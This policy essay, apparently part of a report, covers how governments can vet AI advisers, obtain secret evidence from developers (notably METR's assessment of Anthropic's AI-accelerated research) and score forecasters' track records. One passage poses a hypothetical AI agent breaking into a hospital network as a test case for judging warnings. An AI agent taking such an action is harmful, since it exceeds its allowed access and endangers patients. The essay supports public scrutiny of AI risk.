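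A letter from a company insider deserves more attention because it may lead advisers to evidence. The safety researcher Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026 and warned in an open letter that "the world is in peril" from AI and other crises, according to Euronews (2026). A panel could ask Sharma for specific observations from inside the company. Without them, advisers learn only what one well-placed person believes.

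Companies also lobby on more than one side. The president of OpenAI helped fund a political group that opposes strict state regulation of AI in the United States, while Anthropic gave $20 million to one that supports safeguards. Advisers therefore cannot recognise lobbying by whether someone argues for or against a rule.

Executives can also gain a public platform through other UN bodies on AI. In July 2026 the UN's telecommunications agency convened an AI commission with Salesforce's chief executive as co-chair and Amazon's chief executive as a member, according to Common Dreams. The public may confuse this commission with the separate UN AI Panel, which includes Salesforce's chief scientist.

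A panel can keep a public log of its members' contact with companies and campaigners. The log would record who approached a member about the panel's work, what they wanted and what they offered, including travel, research money or early access to a model. Keeping it would take members a few minutes a week and would show whether one side was getting most of the meetings. Banning contact instead would cut advisers off from useful information.

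### Protecting advisers from abuse

Openness about advisers can also expose them to threats. Sir Jonathan Van-Tam told the Covid inquiry that people had threatened to cut his family's throats. Nature surveyed 321 scientists who had spoken publicly about COVID-19, and 15% reported death threats. Those who had suffered abuse may have been more likely to respond, but even a much lower rate of threats would deter some people from advising a government, and others might continue to advise but soften their findings.

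Governments should arrange protection for advisers before publishing their names. Each adviser needs a police contact, someone to screen messages, and government-funded legal help. Published declarations should omit home addresses and relatives' names. If a panel allows anonymous dissent, readers can still assess the arguments, but the panel should publish financial interests by name because readers need to know who holds an interest to judge it.

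### A member who is also an advocate

Suppose a government invites a professor to join a 12-member AI panel that will assess whether a one-year pause would reduce risk. The professor has signed a letter demanding a pause and earns £15,000 a year advising a charity that campaigns for one. The panel could proceed as follows.

1. Before the appointment, the professor lists all jobs, shares, grants and unpaid posts from the past five years, along with open letters signed and estimates of AI risk given in public. The panel publishes the list without private details.
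2. A lawyer from outside the panel separates interests from opinions. The £15,000 is an interest because the charity may be less willing to pay someone whose panel finds that pauses don't work. The signature is an opinion.
3. The professor either gives up the paid role or stays out of the assessment of pauses. In the second case, the panel can still question the professor as a witness and publish the answers.
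4. If the professor gives up the role, they may help to write the assessment with a member who has argued against a pause. A third member, with no public position, leads the work and edits the text.
5. Before they discuss the evidence, both advocates write down their estimates and what would change their minds.
6. Until the panel publishes, neither campaigns on the question. Afterwards both can, as long as they make clear that they are not speaking for the panel.

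An AI company's employee would go through the same steps, but a salary and shares are usually a much larger interest, so the employee would normally be a witness rather than a panel member. If only that person understands a crucial system, the panel could borrow the IPCC's exception for authors who make a unique contribution. The panel would then keep the employee as a member, publish the conflict and the reasons for the exception, and have somebody else write the conclusion. A chair with a strong public position on a subject should let someone else set the agenda and make the final edit for it. If any member takes a new job or joins another campaign partway through, the panel should update the published list within 14 days and ask the lawyer to review the case again.

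## Getting evidence that is kept secret

Much of the best evidence about frontier AI is in documents that developers or intelligence agencies keep secret. Publishing an adviser's shares and salaries does not help anyone check advice based on documents they cannot see. Governments can still use this evidence, provided that somebody qualified can challenge it and the public learns how much the advice depends on it.

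### Commercial, dangerous and classified information

The right rules for access depend on why the evidence is secret.

| | Commercial secret | Information dangerous to publish | Classified information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Example | How a developer trains its next model | A working method for breaking into hospital systems | An intelligence report on a foreign army's AI |
| Who can see it | Company staff, outsiders the company invites, and regulators with a legal right | People who need it to remove the danger | People with security clearance who need that document for their work |
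| Terms | A confidentiality agreement; a breach can end in a lawsuit | Often an agreed delay, commonly 90 days for a software flaw | Criminal law; a breach can mean prison |
| What an adviser may tell the public | What the agreement allows, usually the conclusions | How serious the danger is and what to do about it, without the method | Only what the government approves |

Restricted access takes time to arrange. In December 2011 a US biosecurity board asked two journals to leave the methods out of papers on making bird flu spread between ferrets. Officials then struggled to find a way to give the details to scientists who had good reason to see them. In March 2012 the board supported publishing revised versions in full, although a third of the members who voted still objected to one of the papers.

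Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) separates information that could help malicious actors from commercially sensitive information, such as details of training. Anthropic redacted METR's assessment because the evidence could speed up other developers. That reason fits both categories, since faster rivals could make AI more dangerous and would also take away Anthropic's lead. An adviser should ask which reason applies to each redacted passage, because a commercial motive is a poor ground for keeping evidence from a regulator that builds no models.

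### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the fullest public example of outsiders examining a developer's secret evidence. It ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and took the equivalent of two or three full-time evaluators, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The evaluators held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on training, staffing and the use of AI, including benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one.

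METR's access had limits. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that Anthropic could decline requests and that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to use the unreleased models. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

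The evidence METR could publish came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, and other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. At 1.9 times the old rate, a year brings almost two years of progress at the earlier pace, while at 1.1 times it brings about a year and five weeks. When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. The difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals.

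METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. For example, if the pace had doubled, it would have risen by only about 20% without AI. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work, though METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Staff could be that much faster while the overall pace rose far less, because an experiment that now takes an hour to set up may still wait days for a computer.

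### What only an insider could check

Access let METR compare what Anthropic knew with what it had told the public. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that in August the company announced AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. According to Brinsa, Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same report. It put its central estimate of the speedup at just under a factor of 2 and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

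Describing 1.97 as less than 2 is accurate, but according to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The wording mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for research sped up by AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the threshold had already been crossed. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

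An earlier review had also found problems. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February risk report and noticed that the company had counted one missing survey answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk from the models was very low, but it relied on evidence from elsewhere because it did not think the report's own evidence was enough to support that conclusion.

In the November assessment, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's own findings depended on them. It published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. The evidence it could not discuss included estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks, and forecasts. Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, infers from this that the private case for acceleration is stronger than the public one. That may be true, but METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had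 several plausible interpretations. Outsiders know only that people who saw more of the evidence settled on a figure of about 2, with a wide range.

On 27 November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked Anthropic for the unredacted assessment. Anthropic refused on 4 December in a letter titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). In it, the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that redaction "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee chair replied the same day, in a letter with the same title (Byrne, 2026), and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

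Byrne argued that a good reason not to publish something is not a reason to withhold it from a committee that will keep it confidential. He is right, though Anthropic could reasonably worry that a copy would leak. To address that, a few members and a technical adviser could read the document in a secure room and take no copies. Commons committees have a formal power to call for papers but few practical ways to enforce it, especially against a foreign company. The US Congress can issue a subpoena, and Mowshowitz supports a proposal that it do so.

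### Two statements from Google DeepMind

In October 2026, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress. According to Decrypt (2026), in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, the lab's internal index of AI ability had risen at a steady rate, and the lab credited the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and investment. Then, in an interview published on 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that recursive self-improvement (here, AI systems helping scientists to build their successors) was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities.

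The two statements can be reconciled. If each new improvement takes twice as much research effort as the last, and AI doubles the effort a lab can make, progress would stay steady, although it would have slowed without AI. Kavukcuoglu may also have been thinking of the weeks since the October report, or speaking loosely in an interview that promoted the company's products.

The published figures on code do not show how much AI has sped up model development. The share of code changes with heavy AI involvement rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). But about 88% of changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions. An adviser would also need to know how fast the models would have improved without AI, and neither of Google's statements includes this. DeepMind's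 steady index does not contradict METR, because two companies can progress at different rates, and a composite index can miss gains that matter in real work.

### What developers have to disclose

Anthropic let METR in voluntarily. A government that wants similar evidence has several routes, some of which have legal force.

| Route | What it compels | Who sees the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| British and American testing agreements | Nothing; a developer can refuse | The government's testing institute |
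| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must test them and report serious incidents. They must also supply documents or access to a model if the European Commission demands it | The Commission and experts it appoints |
| EU code of practice | Nothing for companies that do not sign. Signatories promise a safety framework, a report on each of these models and, in most cases, outside evaluation | The EU's AI Office; the public may get summaries |
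| California's frontier AI law | Large developers must publish a safety framework and a report with each new frontier model. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The public sees the framework and model reports; state officials see the incident reports |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar publications, and incident reports within 72 hours | The public and a new state office |

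The British government relies on companies' goodwill. A minister told MPs on 3 December that the AI Security Institute still tests the most capable models before release, but did not describe the terms (UK Parliament's *USA* (2026)). After the break-in at Hugging Face, the chair of the Commons science committee asked the government what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026)). In the United States, companies including Anthropic have signed a White House accord pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but such a pledge gives the government no right to a particular document.

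The EU has the strongest powers to obtain secret evidence. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Signing the code of practice is voluntary, and Meta declined, but companies that don't sign must still show that they comply with the AI Act.

California's law contains the most useful rule on redactions. Developers may remove trade secrets and information that would endanger public safety, cybersecurity or national security from the documents they publish. But they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the original for five years. They must also regularly send state officials a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company. These summaries cover a danger the public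 cannot see, since a company may use a model to help build its successor months before anyone outside can try it.

Whistleblower laws stop employers from punishing staff who disclose information through the proper channels, but they do not compel anyone to disclose it. California protects employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The EU's whistleblower protections have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and its AI Office accepts confidential reports online. Neither system gives employees a general right to publish trade secrets.

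None of these laws would give a British minister's advisers the evidence that METR could not publish. The Commission could demand documents from Anthropic but would have to keep them confidential, and California's officials would normally get only a summary. Britain would need its own legal power to request the evidence, or an agreement with the EU to share it.

### Iraq and the danger of secret evidence

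The American and British governments justified the invasion of Iraq in March 2003 largely with secret intelligence about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles and no revived nuclear programme. The mistake had many causes, but secrecy kept several people with good reasons for doubt from influencing the decision.

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies completed a classified assessment of Iraq's weapons programmes in under three weeks. The State Department's intelligence bureau disputed the assessment's finding that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The Energy Department, whose experts knew the most about uranium centrifuges, doubted that certain aluminium tubes Iraq had bought were meant for making them. A public version appeared within days. It left out phrases such as "we judge", which marked statements as opinions, and attributed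 the doubts about the tubes to "some" specialists without saying who they were.

Members of Congress could read the classified assessment, including its dissents, before they voted to authorise the war. The Washington Post later reported that no more than six senators and a handful of House members had read past its five-page summary. Giving politicians access to evidence does little if they lack the time or technical help to examine it.

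A similar problem arose inside the British government. Brian Jones, who led a team of weapons specialists at Defence Intelligence, thought the government's public dossier of September 2002 overstated the evidence on Iraq's chemical weapons. His superiors told him that a new report, too sensitive for his team to see, removed the doubt. MI6 withdrew that report in July 2003 because it no longer trusted the source. Lord Butler's official review concluded in 2004 that the specialists should have seen it. They had security clearance, but officials had restricted the report to a smaller group.

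The American claim that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons came mainly from one defector in Germany, codenamed Curveball. German intelligence officers had doubts about him, and American agencies had almost no direct contact with him. The US secretary of state, Colin Powell, still presented the claim to the UN Security Council in February 2003. Curveball admitted in 2011 that he had made the story up.

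Outside checking worked when governments allowed it. In February 2003, the International Atomic Energy Agency received documents that supposedly showed Iraq trying to buy uranium from Niger. Within about five weeks, the agency told the Security Council that the documents were not authentic.

METR has behaved much better than the agencies did in 2002, because it published a wide range, stated that its team was divided and told readers where redactions mattered. But people who rely on its assessment are still trusting a few evaluators whose evidence comes mostly from one company. A government should not take an irreversible step on that basis alone. It could reasonably require more testing, or pay for a second assessment at another developer.

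### Scientists with security clearance

JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists who have advised the US government since 1960, shows that outsiders can challenge secret evidence without publishing it. Its members hold security clearances and keep their university jobs. They study questions from government agencies for several weeks each summer, and most of their reports are classified. They also elect new members themselves, so the agencies that pay for the studies do not choose who writes them.

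In 1995 JASON examined whether the United States needed to keep testing nuclear weapons. The group included veterans of the weapons laboratories. It concluded that the country could maintain confidence in its existing weapons without nuclear tests, and that very small tests would add little. JASON published a summary and its conclusions that August, while the technical evidence stayed classified. About a week later, President Clinton announced support for a treaty banning tests of any size.

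The example is encouraging, but nuclear weapons scientists had decades of test data and a well-established theory. Advisers on AI would have neither for the largest questions. They would also need evidence held by private companies, which a government security clearance does not entitle anyone to see.

The Defense Science Board also advises the Pentagon, but officials appoint its members, many of whom have worked in the defence industry or the military. Their experience gives the board practical knowledge and good contacts with the people who will use its advice. However, appointment by officials makes the board easier for a new administration to reshape. JASON's method, in which members elect new members, is safer for AI, where a government may want reassurance about its own policy. Members may keep electing people like themselves, so some places should be open to public application.

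### Designing a secret assessment

Suppose a government has until 30 June 2027 to decide whether to regulate AI systems that do AI research. It wants to know how much AI is speeding up progress at three developers, all of which consider the evidence secret.

A team of five people cleared to see secret evidence could spend ten weeks on the assessment. The team might include two specialists in measuring AI, an economist, an expert on computing hardware, and someone who has trained frontier models but no longer has a financial interest in any developer. It needs access to the original data and to the researchers who can explain them, because a company's summary may leave out important facts.

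A separate challenge team of three would then spend two weeks looking for mistakes in the assessment. They would have no part in writing it, but would see all the same evidence, which Jones's team could not. They would write a note making the best case that the estimate is too high and the best case that it is too low, and the minister would receive it unedited.

A challenge team for AI should include both people who expect fast progress and people who expect slow progress. In 1976 the CIA let a group of outside experts, known as Team B, use its secret evidence to write a rival assessment of Soviet military aims, but officials had chosen people who already thought the agency was underestimating the threat. When Team B found no evidence that the Soviet Union had deployed a new type of submarine detector, it suggested that the system might exist anyway.

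Someone other than the developer must decide which redactions are justified. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* states that it did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave non-public evidence out of its report. In the new system, a developer would mark each passage it wanted to withhold and give a commercial, safety or national security reason. A judge with a technical adviser could accept or reject the request within 14 days.

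The public summary should state what is missing, who withheld it and how it affected the conclusion. With invented figures, it might read:

> AI at Developer A is probably progressing about twice as fast as in 2024, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. We have medium confidence in this estimate. The public evidence alone suggests about 1.5 times, and we would have low confidence in an estimate based only on that evidence. Developer A withheld its training measurements and forecasts because competitors could use them, and an independent judge agreed. One of the three challengers thinks the withheld evidence fits 1.5 times equally well. Developer A will publish the measurements on 1 July 2028 unless the judge extends the deadline.

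The summary lets a legislator see how much depends on trust without showing competitors how to train a better model. The two levels of confidence are especially useful because they show whether the secret evidence made a difference. If it had made none, a critic could ignore it and argue only about the public evidence.

The release date should depend on the reason for secrecy. Commercial information might be published after 12 months, since training methods go out of date quickly. A software flaw could be made public once developers have fixed it, while a method for making a pathogen might have to stay secret indefinitely. If no date is fixed, the judge should review the decision every year. Otherwise the public might have to wait months, as it did for SAGE's minutes, or until after a crisis, as it did for the doubts about BSE.

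A small team also reduces the risk of theft. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to public AI models in March and probed its systems in May but failed to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information, but called the incidents near-misses. An assessment of three rival developers would be a more attractive target, because a thief could learn the secrets of all three at once. The team could reduce this risk by leaving the original data at each company and taking only its notes.

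### Dependence on the people who grant access

Working inside a company can also make evaluators less independent of it. By October, six METR employees were working in Anthropic's offices on the company's equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). An evaluator who criticises a company too harshly may not be invited back, and METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. One member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

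METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, though it used the company's models for free, mostly for data analysis. METR's *Updates* records funding commitments of about $71 million over six months in 2026. The organisation can therefore survive financially if one company dislikes its conclusions, but it still depends on that company for access to its data.

So far there is no sign that access has silenced METR. It questioned the wording of the August report's estimate of the acceleration, and in May it criticised Anthropic's analysis in some detail. This is good evidence that METR will criticise a company that gives it access, but outsiders cannot tell whether it softened or dropped other criticisms, because they cannot see the evidence behind them.

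Government advisers with security clearances face the same pressure. In 2002 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, ended its contract with JASON after the group refused to accept members the agency had proposed. JASON survived because another part of the Pentagon agreed to sponsor it. An AI team should have more than one source of funding, and no single sponsor should be able to choose or dismiss its members.

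A legal right to evidence can remove the team's most important form of dependence. The EU comes closest to granting one, because the Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and fine a developer that refuses access. A government could also bar team members from working for a developer for 12 months after assessing it. It could replace a third of the members each year, but few people have the necessary skills, and a strict term limit would force some of them out.

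Legal rights also have a drawback, because a company under compulsion may hand over only what the law lists, whereas METR learned a good deal from researchers who were willing to explain what the numbers meant. A government should therefore keep voluntary arrangements like METR's as long as they produce useful evidence, and use its legal power when a developer refuses a request that the team considers essential.

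## Judging advisers by their forecasts

A minister who cannot see the evidence behind a piece of advice can still ask how often the adviser has been right before. Governments should keep records of advisers' forecasts because doing so costs little, though on the gravest AI risks a record may take decades to show much. They should also check that a statement was a forecast before scoring it, since several statements now famous as failed forecasts were not predictions.

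### Forecasts, projections and worst cases

A forecast can be tested against what happens. On 25 March 2020, two days into Britain's lockdown, the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson of Imperial College London told MPs that UK deaths from COVID-19 were unlikely to exceed 20,000 and could be much lower, according to coverage quoted by Truth or Fiction (2020). By 1 July about 48,000 people had died in England alone. Ferguson had assumed that restrictions would continue, and they did for most of that time, so this was a bad forecast.

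A projection is an estimate of what will happen if certain conditions hold. Nine days earlier, Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, had calculated what would happen if nobody did anything to slow the virus. *Impact assessment of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality* (CEBM, 2020), a review from Oxford, summarises the main results. The virus would infect 81% of people in Great Britain, deaths would peak after about three months, and roughly 510,000 people would die.

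A reasonable worst case is a severe but plausible scenario that officials use for planning. In July 2009 the British government planned for up to 65,000 deaths from swine flu, assuming that 30% of the population would fall ill and 0.35% of those people would die. Officials cut the figure to 19,000 in September and 1,000 in October, and the disease killed 457 people in the UK. It is fair to judge the July figure by whether a death rate of 0.35% was plausible on the evidence available that month, not by how many people died.

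Advisers can make their worst cases easier to judge by stating the probability of a worse outcome. If they say 5%, about one in 20 of their worst cases should turn out too mild. If none of the first 20 did, that would be only weak evidence that the advisers were exaggerating, because it would happen 36% of the time even if the 5% were accurate.

### When a warning is heeded

Comparing Imperial's projection of 510,000 deaths with the actual toll cannot show whether the projection was right, because the conditions it assumed never existed. Critics often make this comparison and conclude that Imperial's team was badly wrong. By November 2025 the UK had recorded 230,000 deaths linked to COVID-19, according to The Irish Times' *UK Covid inquiry* (2025), but those deaths occurred over more than five years, with lockdowns and later vaccines.

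Its assumptions can still be checked. If 81% of about 65 million people caught the virus and 510,000 died, the death rate among the infected would be about 1%. A large antibody survey in England that summer put the rate at about 0.9%, so the assumed death rate held up well. The assumption that nobody would change their behaviour was much less realistic, and Ferguson and colleagues wrote that people would very probably do so even without government orders. Fewer than 510,000 people would therefore probably have died if the government had done nothing, so subtracting the real toll from that figure is likely to overstate how many lives lockdown saved.

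Imperial College London's *Imperial researchers model likely impact* reports that the team also projected about 250,000 deaths if the government slowed the epidemic without suppressing it. This was arguably the more important number for ministers, because that scenario was close to their existing policy.

Warnings about AI would be hard to judge if developers acted on them. Suppose advisers warn that an AI agent has a 60% chance of breaking into a hospital network within six months unless developers fix a particular flaw. The developers fix it, and no break-in follows. Engineers could test whether the warning was sound by running the old version of the agent against a copy of the network. But advisers should have to state any such condition in advance. Otherwise, anyone who predicts a disaster that doesn't happen can claim that the warning prevented it.

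### The estimate of 23,000 lives

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry estimated that an earlier lockdown would have saved about 23,000 lives in England. It applied a 48% reduction in first-wave deaths, modelled by Ferguson's team, to the number of people who had died. No future event can confirm or refute the estimate, because it describes what would have happened if the government had acted differently in the past.

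The UK Covid-19 Inquiry described this figure with four degrees of certainty. The main report used "estimated" and "could have", and the chair's statement in the *Module 2 Report* used "the evidence suggests". The press release used "modelling shows". The executive summary, which far more people would read than the 800-page report, used "modelling has established".

On the day the Covid Inquiry published its Module 2 report, Heneghan and Jefferson (2025) complained in *Covid Inquiry Module 2 report published* that the report took premises at face value and gave too little thought to alternative explanations. Johnston (2026) reports in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* that they later accused the inquiry of presenting speculative modelling as settled fact.

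In a letter to the inquiry on 19 February 2026, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, the Office for Statistics Regulation agreed that "established" overstated the confidence in the figure and warned that it could mislead the public. The regulator had also asked Ferguson what the model compared. The imagined scenario moved both the compulsory lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier, but the summary attributed the whole saving to the lockdown.

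The regulator did not question the inquiry's conclusion that lockdown came too late, and that conclusion does not depend on one model. Later estimates suggest that infections in mid-March were growing about fivefold a week. At that rate, stopping the whole epidemic's growth a week earlier would have cut deaths by about 80%, compared with 48% in the model. A gap that wide suggests that it is safe to say "many thousands of lives" but not "23,000".

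### Scoring a forecast

The usual score for a yes-or-no forecast is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. Each outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, averaged over all the questions. A perfect forecaster gets 0, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave 8.6%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. The superforecasters' score on that question is (1 − 0.023)², or 0.95, and the specialists' is (1 − 0.086)², or 0.84. Both are close to 1, the worst possible score, but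 a single question is weak evidence of anyone's skill.

Advisers do best on this score by stating what they believe. Someone who thinks an event has a 10% chance can expect a score of 0.09 by saying so and 0.10 by saying it is impossible. The difference almost disappears for rarer events. If the chance is 1%, the expected scores are 0.0099 and 0.0100 respectively. A logarithmic score is stricter, since an adviser who gives 0% to an event that then happens gets an infinitely bad score.

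### Why quiet years prove little

Suppose one adviser puts the chance of a serious AI accident next year at 10% and another puts it at 1%. A year without one would favour the second adviser by only 1.1 to 1, because the second gave that outcome a 99% chance and the first gave it 90%. A minister who had trusted them equally should then see a 52% chance that the second adviser's estimate is the better one.

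Each further quiet case multiplies the odds by 1.1, so they are 19.2 to 1 after 31 cases and 21.1 to 1 after 32. If the advisers repeat their forecasts every year from 2027, the minister would have to wait until the end of 2058 for odds of at least 20 to 1.

Asking the question every month would not help, because a 10% annual risk is less than 1% a month, and 12 quiet months together still give a factor of 1.1. Counting companies instead of years might help, but only if their risks were independent. If 32 developers rely on the same safeguard, a quiet year at all of them may be closer to one case than to 32.

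A single accident, however, would favour the first adviser by 10 to 1, enough to cancel about 24 quiet cases. A sceptic can therefore look wise over a long quiet period and then lose that advantage after one accident.

Advisers can be compared much sooner on questions where they disagree more. If one gives an event a 70% chance and the other 20%, five or six independent questions of that kind would usually be enough to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favour of one adviser. But it is hard to know whether that adviser is also the better judge of catastrophic risk. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their views on long-term risks, so short-term accuracy gave no reason to favour either the more worried or the less worried forecasters.

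### Track records on epidemics and climate

In 2000 a team that included Ferguson calculated that the data on variant CJD, the human form of BSE, were consistent with anything from 63 to 136,000 deaths in Britain. The toll reached 178, which fell inside the range only because the top was more than 2,000 times the bottom. The team was right to give a range that wide, since nobody yet knew how long the disease took to develop. In 2003, with more cases to study, several of the same researchers estimated that about 40 more people would die, with a range of 9 to 540. Fewer than 60 did. A government that had judged the researchers by the upper figure from 2000 might have dismissed them just before their estimates became useful.

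Neil Ferguson's COVID-19 forecasts erred in both directions. His estimate of 20,000 UK deaths was too low, but in July 2021 he said it was "almost inevitable" that daily cases would reach 100,000 after England lifted its restrictions. Reported cases in the UK had already peaked at about 55,000, and they nearly halved within two weeks. Anyone who quotes only one of these errors can make him look either complacent or alarmist.

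Climate scientists have a better record, and it shows how to score a projection fairly. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 projections of global temperature, published between 1970 and 2007, with later measurements. Ten matched the observed warming. Four projected too much warming and three too little.

Those 17 projections depended on guesses about future emissions as well as on physics, so the researchers also asked how much warming each model implied for a given change in the factors that heat or cool the planet. On that test, 14 of the 17 matched observations. One well-known scenario from 1988 had overestimated warming mainly because it assumed higher emissions of methane and chlorofluorocarbons than occurred. Its physics was more accurate than its headline projection, and a minister would want to know how accurate each was. AI forecasters could be scored the same way if they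 separated their assumptions about computing power and investment from their views on what those inputs would produce.

### Track records on AI

The AI forecasts in the 2022 tournament were mostly too cautious. Across the Olympiad question and three benchmarks, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that occurred, and specialists gave 24.6%. The same people expected too much from climate technology. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the specialists' was 0.60 million.

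The two groups were about equally accurate across the 38 questions settled so far. Individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events or slow trends, which suited the formulas. Still, advisers should not get much credit for forecasts that are no more accurate than these formulas.

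In another exercise, 421 people forecast AI progress in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the outcomes.

| Question, for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result | Forecast was |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best score on a test of fixing real software faults | 88% | 80.9% | Too high |
| Best score on a set of cybersecurity puzzles | 62% | 82% | Too low |
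| Best score on very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% | Almost exact |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too low |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% | Too high |

Someone who is right about a technology's abilities can still be a poor forecaster of its effects on society. These respondents were unusually convinced that AI would advance quickly, yet they underestimated revenue by almost half and overestimated how much the public would care.

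The largest error was about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2040. OpenAI's agents solved one, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, about 28 years before the survey's median date. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher working with the company's internal models proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, on 20 November.

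These forecasts may nevertheless score well in the short run. Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains that the panel counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute accepts the solution, at least two years after publication. Dan Mayland, the superforecaster it interviews, cited this rule when he gave only a 2% chance for 2027, against 40% for 2030. According to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026), the prizes remain unclaimed, so Mayland will probably get an almost perfect score for 2027 even though the event happened in 2026. A government that wants to know what AI can do should ask when a correct solution will exist, and ask separately about official acceptance.

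Public figures have often erred the other way. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had graded five prominent predictions by September, four of them as misses that were too optimistic about AI. One was that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021. The site chooses the loudest claims, so its 20% success rate is weak evidence about experts in general. The State of AI Report, an annual review, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among its own 69 predictions since 2018.

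### How the "AI 2027" authors changed their minds

Few forecasters have left as full a public record as Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who helped write the fast-progress scenario *AI 2027*. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists their AGI forecasts by date. Kokotajlo's median fell from about 2070 in 2018 to 2027 by the end of 2022. It was 2028 when the scenario came out in April 2025, and December 2030 by January 2026. Lifland's median moved from 2031 to 2035 between April 2025 and January 2026.

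Several newspapers exaggerated the change. They compared the year the authors had thought most likely, 2027, with a later median, the date by which the authors saw a 50% chance of AGI. The two can differ by years when a forecaster thinks AGI might arrive much later than expected but cannot arrive much earlier. An official who records a forecast therefore has to note whether it is the most likely year or the median.

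In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. Coding scores had risen more slowly than they expected, while OpenAI's revenue had grown slightly faster. They disclosed that averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories would have given 75%. By August they put the pace at 70% to 90%.

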